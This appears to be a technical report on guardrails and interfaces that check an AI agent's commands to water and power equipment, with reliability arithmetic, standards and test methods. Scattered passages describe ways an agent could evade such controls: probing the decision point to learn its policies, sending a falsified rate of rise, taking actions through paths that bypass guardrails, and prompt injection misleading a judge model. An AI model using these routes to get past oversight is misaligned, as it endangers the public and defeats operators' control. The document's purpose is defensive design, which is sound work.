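Of the judges in AgentTrust's comparison with a usable rate of false alarms, the best missed 0.8% of hazardous commands, far more than the target of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Showing that a guardrail meets that target would also take a very large test. It is probably easier to reduce the number of hazardous commands the guardrail has to catch. The agent could send a new setpoint every hour instead of every 16 seconds, or the PLC could refuse any setpoint above 4.4 metres, so that fewer of the agent's possible commands are hazardous.

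### Independence, and the limit on the ordinary control system

Multiplying 0.04 by 0.005 gives 0.0002, or one joint failure in 5,000 demands, but this is valid only if the guardrail and the safety system fail independently. If both rely on the same inlet valve, and it sticks on one demand in 1,000, neither can shut the inlet when it sticks. The sticking valve alone would then cause 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 overflows a year, five times the tolerable frequency, however good the software is, so the safety system needs its own valve.

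The guardrail must also be independent of the AI it checks. IEC warns that when a failure in the control system creates the demand, protection built from similar equipment may fail for the same reason. If a level sensor that reads too low causes one in ten of the agent's hazardous commands, a guardrail that uses the same sensor will approve all of those commands. It will then miss at least 10% of demands and can't meet a limit of 4%. Similarly, if one copy of a language model proposes commands and another judges them, a planted instruction may mislead both.

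For many utilities, the cheapest option would be to program the guardrail into the control system they already own. IEC 61511 calls this the basic process control system and limits how much protection a designer may credit to it. Ed Marszal, a longtime member of the US committee on the standard, explains the current rule in a 2025 podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. Unless engineers build a protective function in this system to the standard's full requirements, they may credit it with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, so they must assume that it fails at least one in ten times it is needed. Even this credit depends on documentation, regular tests and protection against tampering.

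For the tank, a guardrail in the ordinary control system gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00025 overflows a year

This is two and a half times the tolerable frequency. The target of 0.04 requires a risk reduction of 1 / 0.04 = 25, but the standard allows at most 10. The utility could build the guardrail as a separate system to SIL 1. It could also improve the safety instrumented system so that it fails on only 0.002 of demands, or cut the agent's commands from 10,000 to 4,000 a year. Either of the last two changes would bring the result to exactly 0.0001.

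IEC 61511 also limits how many times a designer can count the same control system as protection in one accident scenario. According to Kenexis, the designer may credit only one protective function in the control system if a failure of that system starts the scenario, and two if something else does. The committee wrote the rule for conventional equipment, so it is unclear whether an AI agent on its own server belongs to the control system. The cautious reading is that it does, because it controls the process. The agent's failure would then count as a control system failure, and a guardrail in the SCADA system would use the only credit. The utility could not also count an operator's response to an alarm from the same system.

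Under Marszal's rule of thumb, two functions in one control system may share the processor but need separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices such as valves. His fault-tree calculations suggest that such a pair can reach a combined risk reduction of 100 but not 1,000. A backup controller takes over only if the system detects a fault in the main controller, so a main controller with an undetected fault keeps running. Marszal therefore rejects the common belief that a backup makes the system redundant. A utility that runs a second copy of its guardrail on standby gains availability, but it should not count the copy as another layer of protection.

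### What happens when the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail that fails closed blocks every proposed action when it loses power, loses its data or takes too long to decide. This is a good default for many commands, since the PLC keeps the previous setpoint. It also removes one reason for attackers to disable the guardrail, since doing so would not let them send unchecked commands.

But blocking a command can be dangerous. Suppose two power lines each carry 80 megawatts to a city, and each can carry 100 for long periods. A storm brings one down, and the other carries all 160. In five minutes it will overheat and disconnect, and the whole city will lose power. An AI system proposes disconnecting customers who use 60 megawatts, which would save the line. The guardrail has lost its connection to the grid measurements, so it can't check whether the command is right.

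Let *q* be the probability that the command is wrong and no customers need to be disconnected. If the guardrail passes a wrong command, 60 megawatts of customers lose power for nothing. If it blocks a right one, 160 lose power instead of 60, a difference of 100. Measured by lost supply alone, passing the command is better when

60*q* < 100(1 − *q*), so *q* < 0.625

On this reckoning, the guardrail should pass the command even if it is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

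*q* is hard to estimate. It may be tiny on an ordinary day, but whatever disabled the guardrail may also have corrupted the AI's data. If an intruder cut the connection to send a false command, *q* is close to 1. The operator can't tell which situation applies in the five minutes available. Intruders also have a reason to disable a guardrail if they know it lets commands through when it fails.

It is probably best to give the urgent action to a conventional relay instead of the AI. The relay can measure the current in the surviving line and disconnect a fixed group of customers when it stays too high. The AI's commands can then fail closed without putting the city at risk, because nobody depends on them in an emergency. If the utility wants the AI to choose which customers to disconnect, the relay could accept the AI's choice in advance and act on it only when it measures an overload.

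For the tank, the default can depend on the direction of the command. When the guardrail fails, it could block commands that raise the level and pass those that lower it. This may still be unsafe if the agent shuts the inlet while firefighters are drawing on the tank.

Process plants also have fallbacks milder than a full stop. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a safety system cuts off the fuel. Restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, so many operators first let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum that can't damage the tubes. The heater stays in that state until the flow returns. An AI-managed tank could have a similar intermediate state, with the PLC holding the level at 3.5 metres by itself while staff repair the guardrail.

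The specification should describe the physical result of a failure, such as "inlet shut, outlet unchanged", because "fail closed" can confuse people. In the flare system that Lundteigen and colleagues analyse, a valve normally stays shut, and the hazard is that it remains shut when gas pressure builds up, so the designers made it open when it fails. The specification should give the physical result separately for a late decision, for missing data and for a fault in the guardrail, since the right response may differ.

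### AI inside the safety function

A guardrail made of fixed rules is conventional software, and the existing standards apply to it. If a language model judges the commands, the protective function itself contains AI, and much less guidance exists. The main document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). It covers AI within a safety function, the use of AI to develop safety functions, and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A guardrail with fixed rules belongs to the last group. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers guidance but no requirements that a supplier could claim to meet.

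The report sorts AI systems by how a designer uses them and by how well existing safety methods suit the technology. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that in one category, usage level D, the AI is not part of the safety function and existing risk reduction measures are sufficient. The agent at the water works would fit level D if the guardrail and the safety instrumented system met their targets. The same paper describes how other researchers extended the report's designs with a guard on the AI's inputs and a mandatory monitor of its inputs, internal processes and outputs.

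The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can cover what they miss. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. A large language model would probably fall into Class III today, although the report's categories can be interpreted differently.

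These classes are now being added to IEC 61508. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the general part of the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It has no such provision for Class III software. Under the draft, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could mislead buyers by truthfully advertising SIL 2 hardware for a guardrail whose language model has no safety rating.

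None of this is in force yet, because the third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation. Voting on the general part closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the second edition (2010) applies.

TS 22440 would turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. Its first part again covers conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The British body, BSI, adds that the document will discuss how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. DIN lists the first part as a project, and the third part, which contains examples, was at ISO/IEC's committee-draft stage when comments closed in April 2026. The series seems to be unpublished, so a supplier can't yet claim to comply with it.

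In the meantime, a utility can follow AgentTrust and add a language model that can only make the fixed rules' verdict stricter. The utility would then base its reliability claim on the rules alone, even if the model catches more. The model's false blocks would still count against the limit of one a week.

### Tampering

The reliability calculation assumes that hazardous commands and guardrail failures coincide only by chance, but an intruder can make them coincide. Someone who raises the guardrail's limit from 4.5 to 45 metres changes its probability of failure from 0.04 to 1, and then needs only one hazardous command to place a demand on the safety instrumented system, which fails on 0.005 of demands. Even if nothing else went wrong, the utility could tolerate only 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02 such intrusions a year, or one every 50 years. No utility can predict intruders' actions well enough to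 justify such a figure.

Functional safety standards largely leave protection against tampering to other standards. BSI's draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised acts when they analyse hazards, but it does not cover precautions against them and refers readers to the IEC 62443 series. Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has also required a security risk assessment that includes deliberate attacks, according to Kenexis.

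IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. It requires engineers to divide a site into zones with similar security needs and control every connection between them. Each zone gets a target security level based on the threat it must withstand, from level 1 for accidental misuse to level 4 for skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels have no fixed relation to SILs, so a guardrail can be reliable enough for SIL 1 and still be vulnerable to an attacker with a stolen password.

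For the tank, the specification could put the AI agent, the guardrail and the safety instrumented system in separate zones, with no account able to change settings in more than one. It should state who may change the 4.5-metre limit, from which workstation, and how staff would detect an unapproved change. It should also treat the agent as a possible intruder. Withholding passwords is not enough, because the OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach needed none. The connection between the agent's zone and the guardrail's should carry proposed commands and replies, but nothing that can alter the guardrail's rules.

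## What would a common interface have to carry?

A common interface would be an agreed format for messages between AI systems, guardrails and equipment. It would have to carry at least the command, the state of the plant, the age of that information and the guardrail's decision. No published standard for infrastructure seems to cover all of this. Two recent software interfaces deal with the request and the decision, and older industrial protocols deal with measurements and reliable delivery.

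### The integration problem

Without a common format, every AI system needs its own link to every guardrail. If 20 suppliers each sell an AI system to utilities and 10 each sell a guardrail, connecting every pair takes 200 links. With a common format, each supplier writes one link, for a total of 30. The number of links affects safety as well as cost, because each link needs retesting whenever the product at either end changes, and a mistake in one can let a bad command through.

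Software companies already lack a common interface for these checks. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes a gateway that runs a customer's own check before passing on an agent's request. The data format depends on the type of system behind the gateway, so a check written for one product would probably need rewriting for another. In their talk *Interceptors for MCP*, Bloomberg employees Degiorgio and Chan (2026) list comparable mechanisms in Claude Code and from OpenAI, and call the result a "middleware crisis".

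A waterworks with one agent and one guardrail needs a single link between them, with or without a common interface. The common interface helps later, when the waterworks wants to replace the guardrail without rebuilding the connection to the agent.

### Three links

The messages cross three links, which have different jobs:

| Link | What it carries at the water tank | Nearest existing interfaces |
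|---|---|---|
| Proposal link: AI system to enforcement point | The agent's request to open the inlet | Model Context Protocol |
| Decision link: enforcement point to decision point | The request with its circumstances, and the decision in return | AuthZEN; proposed interceptors for the Model Context Protocol |
| Equipment link: enforcement point to equipment | The command to the valve, and measurements in return | OPC UA; IEC 61850 in substations |

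The links also need different degrees of trust. A guardrail treats everything from the AI system as a proposal, so a malicious message on the proposal link should do no harm as long as the check works. A forged approval on the decision link opens the valve. A false level reading on the equipment link can lead the guardrail to approve an action that would be safe if the reading were true but instead floods the site.

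If a supplier builds the decision point and the enforcement point into one device, the decision link is internal and needs no standard. A utility needs a standard if it wants to buy the two parts separately or to run several enforcement points from one decision point.

### AuthZEN and the decision link

The closest match for the decision link is *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for login and access control. The standard, commonly called AuthZEN after its working group, reached its final version in January 2026. It lets an enforcement point from one supplier work with a decision point from another, and leaves the policy language and rules to the decision point.

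A request has three required parts and one optional part:

- The subject is the person or machine that wants to act, with a type and an identifier, such as "AI agent" and "agent-7".
- The action has a name, such as "open", and may have further properties, such as how far.
- The resource is the target, again with a type and an identifier, such as "valve" and "tank-3-inlet".
- The context, which is optional, describes the circumstances, such as the time of day.

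The response contains a true-or-false decision and may include its own context, which can hold reasons. In one example, Gazitt and colleagues give one reason for administrators and another for ordinary users. A plant could use this to avoid a problem seen in the Aachen test, where the full text of a refusal revealed that key staff were absent. It could give the engineers the full reason and tell the agent only to wait.

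AuthZEN was not designed for physical equipment, and several of its rules would cause trouble there. It doesn't require units for numbers, so a level of 4.7 could be in metres or feet. Receivers must also ignore any field they don't recognise, which keeps old and new versions of office software compatible. But if a utility adds the age of the level reading to its requests, a decision point that doesn't recognise that field will ignore it and may approve a command based on an old reading. A version for plants would need a way to mark some fields as essential, so that a receiver refuses the request if it doesn't understand them. Responses have the same problem. An approval might come with the condition "for the next three seconds only", but an enforcement point that doesn't understand the condition is not required to reject the approval, though it may.

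AuthZEN can put several requests in one message, but the decision point evaluates each one independently. In the earlier example of two valves that both supply a hospital, the decision point could approve requests to close both A and B, because it evaluates each request as if the other valve will stay open. To check coordinated changes, a plant would need a further option that evaluates their combined result.

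The decision point also has to trust the enforcement point to send correct values. This is reasonable when both belong to the utility, but the enforcement point must take the water level from the plant. If it copies the level from the agent's request, the agent is supplying the data used to judge that request.

Gazitt and colleagues warn that an attacker could send many requests to work out the policies, and recommend that the decision point authenticate the enforcement point. This keeps outsiders away but does little to stop an AI agent from probing, because its requests arrive through an enforcement point that has already authenticated itself. The optional search functions, which list the actions a subject may take on a resource, would make probing even easier, so a plant should probably switch them off for AI agents.

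### Approval after a refusal

A true-or-false decision leaves no room for "ask the supervisor". McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a first draft from June 2026, adds this without changing the decision itself. Suppose that an agent proposes to drain tank 3 for cleaning, which needs a supervisor's approval:

1. The decision point refuses, and marks the refusal as one that an approval could resolve.
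2. The enforcement point submits a request for approval and receives a task handle, which works like a ticket number.
3. The supervisor approves the request 40 minutes later.
4. The enforcement point finds out by checking the ticket or receiving a notification.
5. The enforcement point sends the original request to the decision point again, and only a new approval from the decision point permits the action.

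The last step suits physical plants well. If another tank goes out of service during those 40 minutes, the decision point can still deny the request to drain tank 3, even though the supervisor has agreed. The task handle also survives a restart of the enforcement point, so the request need not be lost in a power cut.

McGuinness limits the procedure to refusals for missing authority and excludes those for missing information. A refusal because the level reading is too old should therefore lead to a new reading, without a supervisor's approval. This distinction could spare operators many pointless approvals if the decision point returns the correct reason for each refusal.

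The draft deliberately leaves out how the approver finds and handles requests. This is a large omission for a control room, where the screen layout may determine whether an operator reads a request or approves it out of habit. The draft also doesn't treat urgent requests differently, so the plant still needs a fallback for those.

### Interceptors for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol released by Anthropic in 2024, is how many AI agents call tools in other systems. It standardises tool calls but not the checks on them. According to its charter, an MCP working group formed in April 2026 aims to add interceptors (proposal SEP-1763), which software could discover and run through the protocol much as it does tools. The group's leaders come from Bloomberg and Saxo Bank.

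There are two types. Degiorgio and Chan define them as functions:

validator: (*P*; *T*) → *D*

mutator: (*P*; *T*) → *P*′

*P* is the message's content. *T* specifies which kinds of message the interceptor applies to, and whether it acts on requests or responses. *D* is a decision and *P*′ is a changed message. If an agent requests a level of 6.0 metres, a validator can refuse the request and a mutator can lower the requested level to 4.5 metres. Mutators can therefore trim requests, which AuthZEN cannot do.

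*Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026) proposes an audit mode for validators and mutators. In this mode, a validator logs what it would have blocked but lets it through, and a mutator calculates its change without applying it. A water utility could run a new limit in audit mode for a month, count the false blocks, and then enforce the limit by changing one field. But anyone who changed the field back would make the guardrail log the agent's commands without blocking or changing them, so the utility would have to protect this field as carefully as the limits.

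An earlier version had a third type for observation only. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen, one of the group's leaders, wanted to keep it because he found it confusing to have a validator whose result doesn't matter. Degiorgio replied that audit mode lets engineers test exactly the logic they will later enforce. Degiorgio seems to have the better argument for office software. Pedersen's version has an advantage in a plant, because no single field can turn a blocking check into one that only observes.

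If an interceptor crashes or times out, the default is to block the message, which fits the practice of failing closed. The operator can change this default for each interceptor, and the caller can set a time limit in milliseconds for each check.

The order of the checks is harder to fit to a plant. Validators run in parallel, and mutators run one after another by priority number. Mutators run before validators on the sender's side, but validators run first on the receiver's side so that nothing changes or uses an incoming message before they have checked it. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) explains that this order always places the check at the boundary between two zones of trust.

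At the receiving end, a mutator can therefore change a command after the last check. Suppose a tank's maximum setpoint is 4.5 metres and the agent requests 4.4, which the plant's validator approves. A mutator then adds 0.2 metres to correct for a sensor that reads too high, and the controller receives 4.6. NE 178 avoids this by translating the request into plant values and then checking those values. A plant that uses MCP interceptors would need another check after the last mutator.

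For infrastructure, it is safer to run interceptors on the server than on the client, the program that sends the tool call. In Degiorgio's revision, running a series of interceptors is a convenience for the client, and the protocol has no method for it. A client that skips this step could skip the checks. A server can prevent this by running the checks itself, which Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026), an implementation in the Go programming language, allows.

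Interceptors are still a proposal. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), from a project that makes a similar product, the original proposal closed on 22 April 2026 and a revised one, still open on 1 May, replaced it. WorkOS, however, described the original as open in July. Neither source reports that the project has accepted the proposal. In May 2026 the official index, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, listed 32 final and four accepted proposals, none for interceptors. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* classes the interceptor repository as experimental, so its contents can change at any time. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced five priority areas in August. One covers agent identity and security, but none is specifically about interceptors.

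Even a finished extension would be off by default, and developers could choose not to support it. If only one side supports an extension, that side can continue without it or reject the request. A plant would have to reject the request, since continuing would mean running without the guardrail.

Other protocols for agents may follow. In July, participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's protocols, supported forming a working group on agent protocols by 154 to 51, but they did not support the initial scope as written (IETF, 2026). Only 42 said they were willing to implement the protocols. It is too early to tell whether this work will include a place for a guardrail.

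### What industrial communication adds

Both software interfaces can carry a water level, but neither requires the details that make the level usable. OPC UA (IEC 62541), a widely used industrial protocol, handles this better. An OPC UA server can return a reading with its data type, quality code and measurement time, and can also publish the unit and normal range. A decision point would then receive the floating-point number 4.70, in metres, marked as good quality and measured at 14:00:00.

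The quality code matters because a broken sensor often leaves its last value in memory. A reading of 4.70 still looks normal an hour after the cable has come loose, and only the code or the timestamp shows that something is wrong. OPC UA also has standard codes for refusing a command, for example because a value is out of range or the user lacks permission. But a success code normally means only that the server accepted the value, so the guardrail has to read the valve's position to find out whether it moved.

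OPC UA does not guarantee that engineers fill in all these details correctly. Some installations publish no units, and a timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. If a sensor's clock runs eight seconds fast, a reading that is ten seconds old appears to be two seconds old.

The messages must also arrive intact, on time and from the right sender. Safety engineers do this over ordinary networks using the black-channel principle, which IEC 61784-3 describes. They assume the network may lose, repeat, delay, reorder, misdirect or corrupt any message. They add a safety layer at each end to detect these errors, so they don't need to certify the switches and cables in between.

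The safety layer adds a few simple checks to each message. A sequence number reveals messages that are missing, repeated or out of order. A time limit reveals delay if no valid message arrives within a fixed period. A connection identifier reveals messages from the wrong sender. A checksum, a number calculated from the content, reveals corruption. A good 32-bit checksum misses about one in 2³², or 4.3 billion, randomly corrupted messages. When the receiver detects an error, it normally switches its outputs to values the designer has defined as safe.

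A guardrail's approvals need similar protection. Suppose the decision point approves opening the inlet at noon, when the tank is half empty, and a network fault delivers a second copy of the approval at three o'clock, when the tank is nearly full. The copy has the right sender and a correct checksum, so only the sequence number or the time limit would stop it. AuthZEN doesn't require a field for either. Its request identifier is optional, though the decision point must return one if it receives it. Nothing in a plain decision limits how long the approval lasts.

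The black channel has two limits here. A checksum protects against accidents but not attackers, who can calculate a new checksum for a changed message. The links therefore also need cryptographic signatures or encryption. The safety layer also only ensures that the receiver gets what the sender sent, so it will still deliver a dangerous command from an agent.

### How the interfaces compare

The table combines OPC UA with a black-channel safety layer, since a plant can use them together. The NAMUR column covers NE 178 for single requests and NE 194 for continuous control.

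| | AuthZEN 1.0 | MCP interceptors (proposal) | OPC UA with a safety layer | NAMUR | IEC 61850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command semantics | Name and free-form properties | Tool name and arguments | Typed values, with units if published | Purpose, translated by plant rules | Standard operations on modelled equipment |
| Plant state | Optional, in free-form fields | No standard field | Readings with a quality code | Checked on the plant's side | Interlocks and synchronism check |
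| Age of data | No required field | No standard field | Time of measurement | Freeze-time check in NE 194 | Time attached to readings |
| Deadline | None | Time limit for each check | Time limit for each safety message | Watchdog in NE 194 | Selection expires |
| Modified commands | No | Yes, by mutators | No | Translation can add linked changes | No |
| Reasons for refusal | Optional, no fixed codes | Messages from validators | Standard status codes | Status of the request | Standard codes, unevenly supported |
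| Behaviour on failure | Errors in single evaluations count as refusals | Blocks by default | Switches to predefined safe values | Switches to a predefined fallback in NE 194 | Device refuses an operation without a valid selection, where it requires one |
| Audit record | Optional request identifier | Log from audit mode | Optional audit events | Stored requests and responses in both German systems | Origin category and identifier |

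No interface in the table has a strong entry in every row. The two software interfaces describe the sender and the decision well but the plant poorly. The industrial ones have the opposite weakness, because their designers assumed the sender would be competent. A utility could use AuthZEN on the decision link and OPC UA on the equipment link, but someone would still have to define how an AuthZEN request represents a reading's unit, quality and time.

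The row on modified commands has the least agreement. Only MCP interceptors are meant to trim a request, and the interceptor that does this, called a mutator, returns its result to the software that called it, which might not pass it on to the agent. With AuthZEN, the decision point could refuse a request for 6.0 metres and give 4.5 metres as the highest permitted value, and the agent could then request that. This takes two rounds, but the approved value is then one the agent itself requested. For slow processes such as filling a tank, two rounds are probably better.

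### One message from start to finish

Suppose an agent asks to open the inlet of tank 3, where the latest level reading is 4.70 metres. The tank has no separate safety system, so the inflow limit is the 4.75 metres calculated earlier. A guardrail that compared the two numbers would approve the request.

But the reading is ten seconds old, and the level can rise by 0.01 metres a second. The water may therefore have reached

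4.70 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.80 metres

This is above the limit, so the guardrail blocks the action. The calculation is slightly too strict, because the limit already allows for the sensor's normal delay. If that allowance is two seconds, only eight seconds count and the result is 4.78 metres, which is still too high.

The message would need the following fields. Those marked "proposal" are inferences from this example and do not come from any published standard.

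| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | agent-7 | AuthZEN subject |
| Sender is an AI system | Yes | Proposal |
| Target and action | Inlet valve of tank 3, open fully | AuthZEN resource and action |
| Level | 4.70 metres, good quality | OPC UA |
| Time of the reading | 14:00:00 | OPC UA |
| Time of the request | 14:00:10 | AuthZEN context (optional) |
| Sequence number | 5,118 | Black channel |
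| Latest useful time for a decision | 14:00:11 | Proposal |
| Fields the receiver must understand | Level, unit, time of the reading | Proposal |
| Decision | False | AuthZEN decision |
| Reason | Reading too old for this level | AuthZEN allows reasons; the code is a proposal |
| Approval valid until | Empty, because the guardrail refused | Proposal |

The table deliberately omits the maximum rate of rise, 0.01 metres a second, because it belongs in the decision point's own settings, where the agent can't change it. If the agent could send this rate, it could send 0.001, which would lower the calculated level to 4.71 metres and get approval.

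The reason for refusal affects what the agent does next. If the reason were "tank too full", it should stop trying to fill the tank. Because the reading is too old, the enforcement point can obtain a new one and repeat the request. The greatest permissible age depends on the level:

greatest age = (4.75 − level) / 0.01

When the tank level is 4.70 metres, the reading may be at most five seconds old, and at 4.00 metres it may be up to 75 seconds old. The fixed two-second limit in the tank's specification is simpler and easier to test, but it blocks more requests than necessary when the level is low.

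Suppose a new reading gives 4.71 metres and is one second old. The water may now be at 4.72 metres, so the guardrail approves. With the inlet fully open, the level could reach 4.75 metres three seconds later. The approval should therefore expire after three seconds, and an enforcement point that receives it after five should discard it. The guardrail must also be able to shut the inlet when the level reaches 4.75 metres, because letting the approval expire does not close a valve that is already open.

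More information would allow a less cautious decision. The calculation allows for water flowing in at full rate during those first ten seconds. If the decision point also had reliable records that every inlet was shut throughout, it could rule out a rise, and the original reading of 4.70 would have been good enough. Each extra field reduces false refusals but adds another measurement that can be wrong.

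The clock error described above would defeat the check. With a clock eight seconds fast, the first reading would appear to be two seconds old, the calculated level would be 4.72 metres, and the guardrail would approve a request it should refuse. Engineers could guard against this by having the enforcement point use its own clock to record when the sensor's value last changed, and treat a large disagreement between the clocks as a fault.

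### The risk of a common failure

A common interface could create a common point of failure. If every utility uses the same format, many will probably use the same software library to read it, and one flaw in that library could let an attacker into every utility that uses it.

Suppose 50 utilities each have a guardrail with its own interface, and each interface has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach. On average, one utility a year suffers a breach. If all 50 instead share a library with the same 2% chance, the average is the same, but all 50 are breached together about once in 50 years. For an electricity grid this is much worse, because neighbouring utilities can't help each other when all of them have been breached.

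But a shared library gets more testing than 50 private ones. If this cut the chance to 0.2%, all 50 would fail together about once in 500 years. The shared library would then cause less harm overall if a joint failure was less than 500 times as harmful as a single one. For 50 separate water works, a joint failure might be around 50 times as harmful, perhaps somewhat more if repair crews are scarce, so sharing looks better. For companies on one grid, a joint failure might black out a continent, so it is much less clear whether sharing is better. These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

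A common format does not require common software, so regulators or large buyers could insist on several independent libraries. The MCP project takes a small step towards this by requiring two independent implementations of each stable extension, but one is for the client and the other for the server, so every server could still run the same code. Independent libraries also can't fix a flaw in the format itself. If the standard required receivers to ignore unknown fields, every correct implementation would ignore the age of a reading if it didn't recognise that field.

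A single company faces a similar risk. If a utility sends every AI command through one central decision point that fails closed, it loses all AI control when that server stops. A decision point at each site costs more but limits an outage to that site, and the common format makes it easier to run the same rules at every site.

### Differences between sectors

Sectors differ in speed and meaning, which critics could also cite as a reason one interface can't work. Speed is a weaker reason than it first appears, because the commands that an AI system might plausibly send, such as new setpoints and planned switching, usually leave more time than a protective relay has. The tank allows 20 seconds, while a relay has to react to a short circuit in a small fraction of a second. AuthZEN's required transport, the web protocol HTTPS with text messages, is too slow for the relay, but the relay acts on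 its own measurements and doesn't wait for an AI system. AuthZEN also permits other transports, so faster ones could carry the same fields.

A more serious problem is that the same command can have opposite effects in different systems. Opening a valve lets water flow, but opening a circuit breaker stops the current. Closing a tank's inlet is usually safe, whereas closing a breaker can put voltage on a line where people are working. A general guardrail that always allowed closing would protect a water works but endanger a substation. A longer list of standard commands would not solve this by itself, because a command's safety also depends on the equipment around it.

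A common interface could leave the meanings of terms such as "open" to each sector and standardise only the outer part of the message, which would hold the sender, target, times, sequence number, decision, reason and expiry. A water industry vocabulary would define "open" for valves, as IEC 61850 already does for breakers. OPC UA works in roughly this way, with a general core and extra specifications for particular industries.

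A shared outer format with separate vocabularies and rules for each sector would give up part of the saving from a common interface. A guardrail supplier selling to water, power and chemical companies would have to support and test three vocabularies and three sets of rules. But it would need only one way of handling deadlines, old readings and expired approvals, which are the parts that existing software interfaces handle worst. The shared format therefore seems worth trying on the decision link. There is less to gain on the equipment link, because plants already have working protocols that would be expensive to replace.

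Whatever format a utility adopts, it should keep at least one protection that doesn't use that format. At the tank, this could be a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve. The switch would shut the inlet even if the guardrail's library had a flaw, its clock was wrong and the decision point had approved the command.

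## How can one show that a guardrail works?

A guardrail prevents an overflow only if the hazardous command reaches it, it judges the command correctly, and its decision takes effect in time. Each needs its own test. If *c* is the share of hazardous commands that reach the guardrail, *j* the share of those it judges correctly, and *t* the share of correct decisions that take effect in time, the probability of failure on demand is

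*p* = 1 − *c* · *j* · *t*

With *c* = 0.95, *j* = 0.99 and *t* = 0.99, *p* is about 0.07. That exceeds the tank's limit of 0.04, even though the developer could truthfully advertise that the guardrail judges 99% of hazardous commands correctly.

### Which actions reach the guardrail

An AI agent can affect other systems without making a tool call that a guardrail would catch. For example, it might start a program that opens its own network connection, or schedule a job to run later. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and describes eight designs for placing a control, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

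Their software, also called guardscope, first analyses a control's source code and predicts which paths the control can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent framework. No language model is involved, so every run contains the same actions. Before measuring, the software sends one forbidden action and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up could look like one with poor coverage.

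A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. The software compares this record with the control's log and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network filter, stopped the action. If the control's log shows an action as denied, the software confirms that the kernel record contains no trace of it.

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with the agent framework Pi, and repeated the simplest gateway design with a second framework, OpenClaw. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway, Pi's own permission system and policy engine, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel.

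| Design | Paths always checked, by analysis (of 15) | Result of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing checked |
| Gateway for tool calls over the web protocol HTTP | 1 | Only those tool calls checked |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | Also prevented two direct network actions |
| The same, with local tool calls sent through the gateway | 3 | Both tested kinds of tool call checked |
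| Permission system in the agent framework | 5 | All seven tool calls checked, eight other actions bypassed |
| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | The same |
| Policy engine in the agent framework | 5 | The same, with one action denied |
| Kernel | 13 | Seven actions checked, eight bypassed, including all seven tool calls |

Adding a gateway to the permission system gave the controls more information about each tool call but covered no further paths. Five of the 15 paths bypass every design outside the kernel. ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the permission system missed, but none of the tool calls. Combining ActPlane with the permission system would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination. The kernel also has little information about an action's purpose. It can record that a program opened a file, but not which tool call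 was responsible.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the middle column is based on analysis. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, whether or not the control judged it correctly. The tests used ordinary servers and no industrial equipment.

A water works could still borrow the method of comparing the guardrail's log with an independent record, either from the PLC or from a passive recorder on the cable in front of it. Suppose the PLC recorded 900 setpoint changes in a month, the guardrail allowed 830, and operators entered 60. The other ten are unexplained, and someone should find out how they reached the PLC.

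### What a block rate leaves out

Developers usually report a block rate, the share of dangerous cases in a test set that the guardrail stopped. This rate only partly measures how well the guardrail judges commands, because it leaves out harmless commands that the guardrail also stopped and applies only to the cases in the set.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on AI evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

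A benchmark can provide much weaker evidence when its cases resemble each other. Suppose a guardrail blocks all 2,500 dangerous commands in a benchmark. If they are independent samples of the dangerous commands it will face, its failure probability is very likely below 0.12%. If the developer made them by varying 25 templates, and the guardrail handles all variants of a template alike, the benchmark gives only 25 independent results, and the failure probability could be as high as 11%.

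Developers can also tune a guardrail to a known test, as Yang did with AgentTrust. Hidden test data would prevent this. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began offering tests on hidden data in July 2026, but its first three tasks are in image analysis.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a guardrail fails on each hazardous command with probability *p*, independently of the others. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%:

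(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

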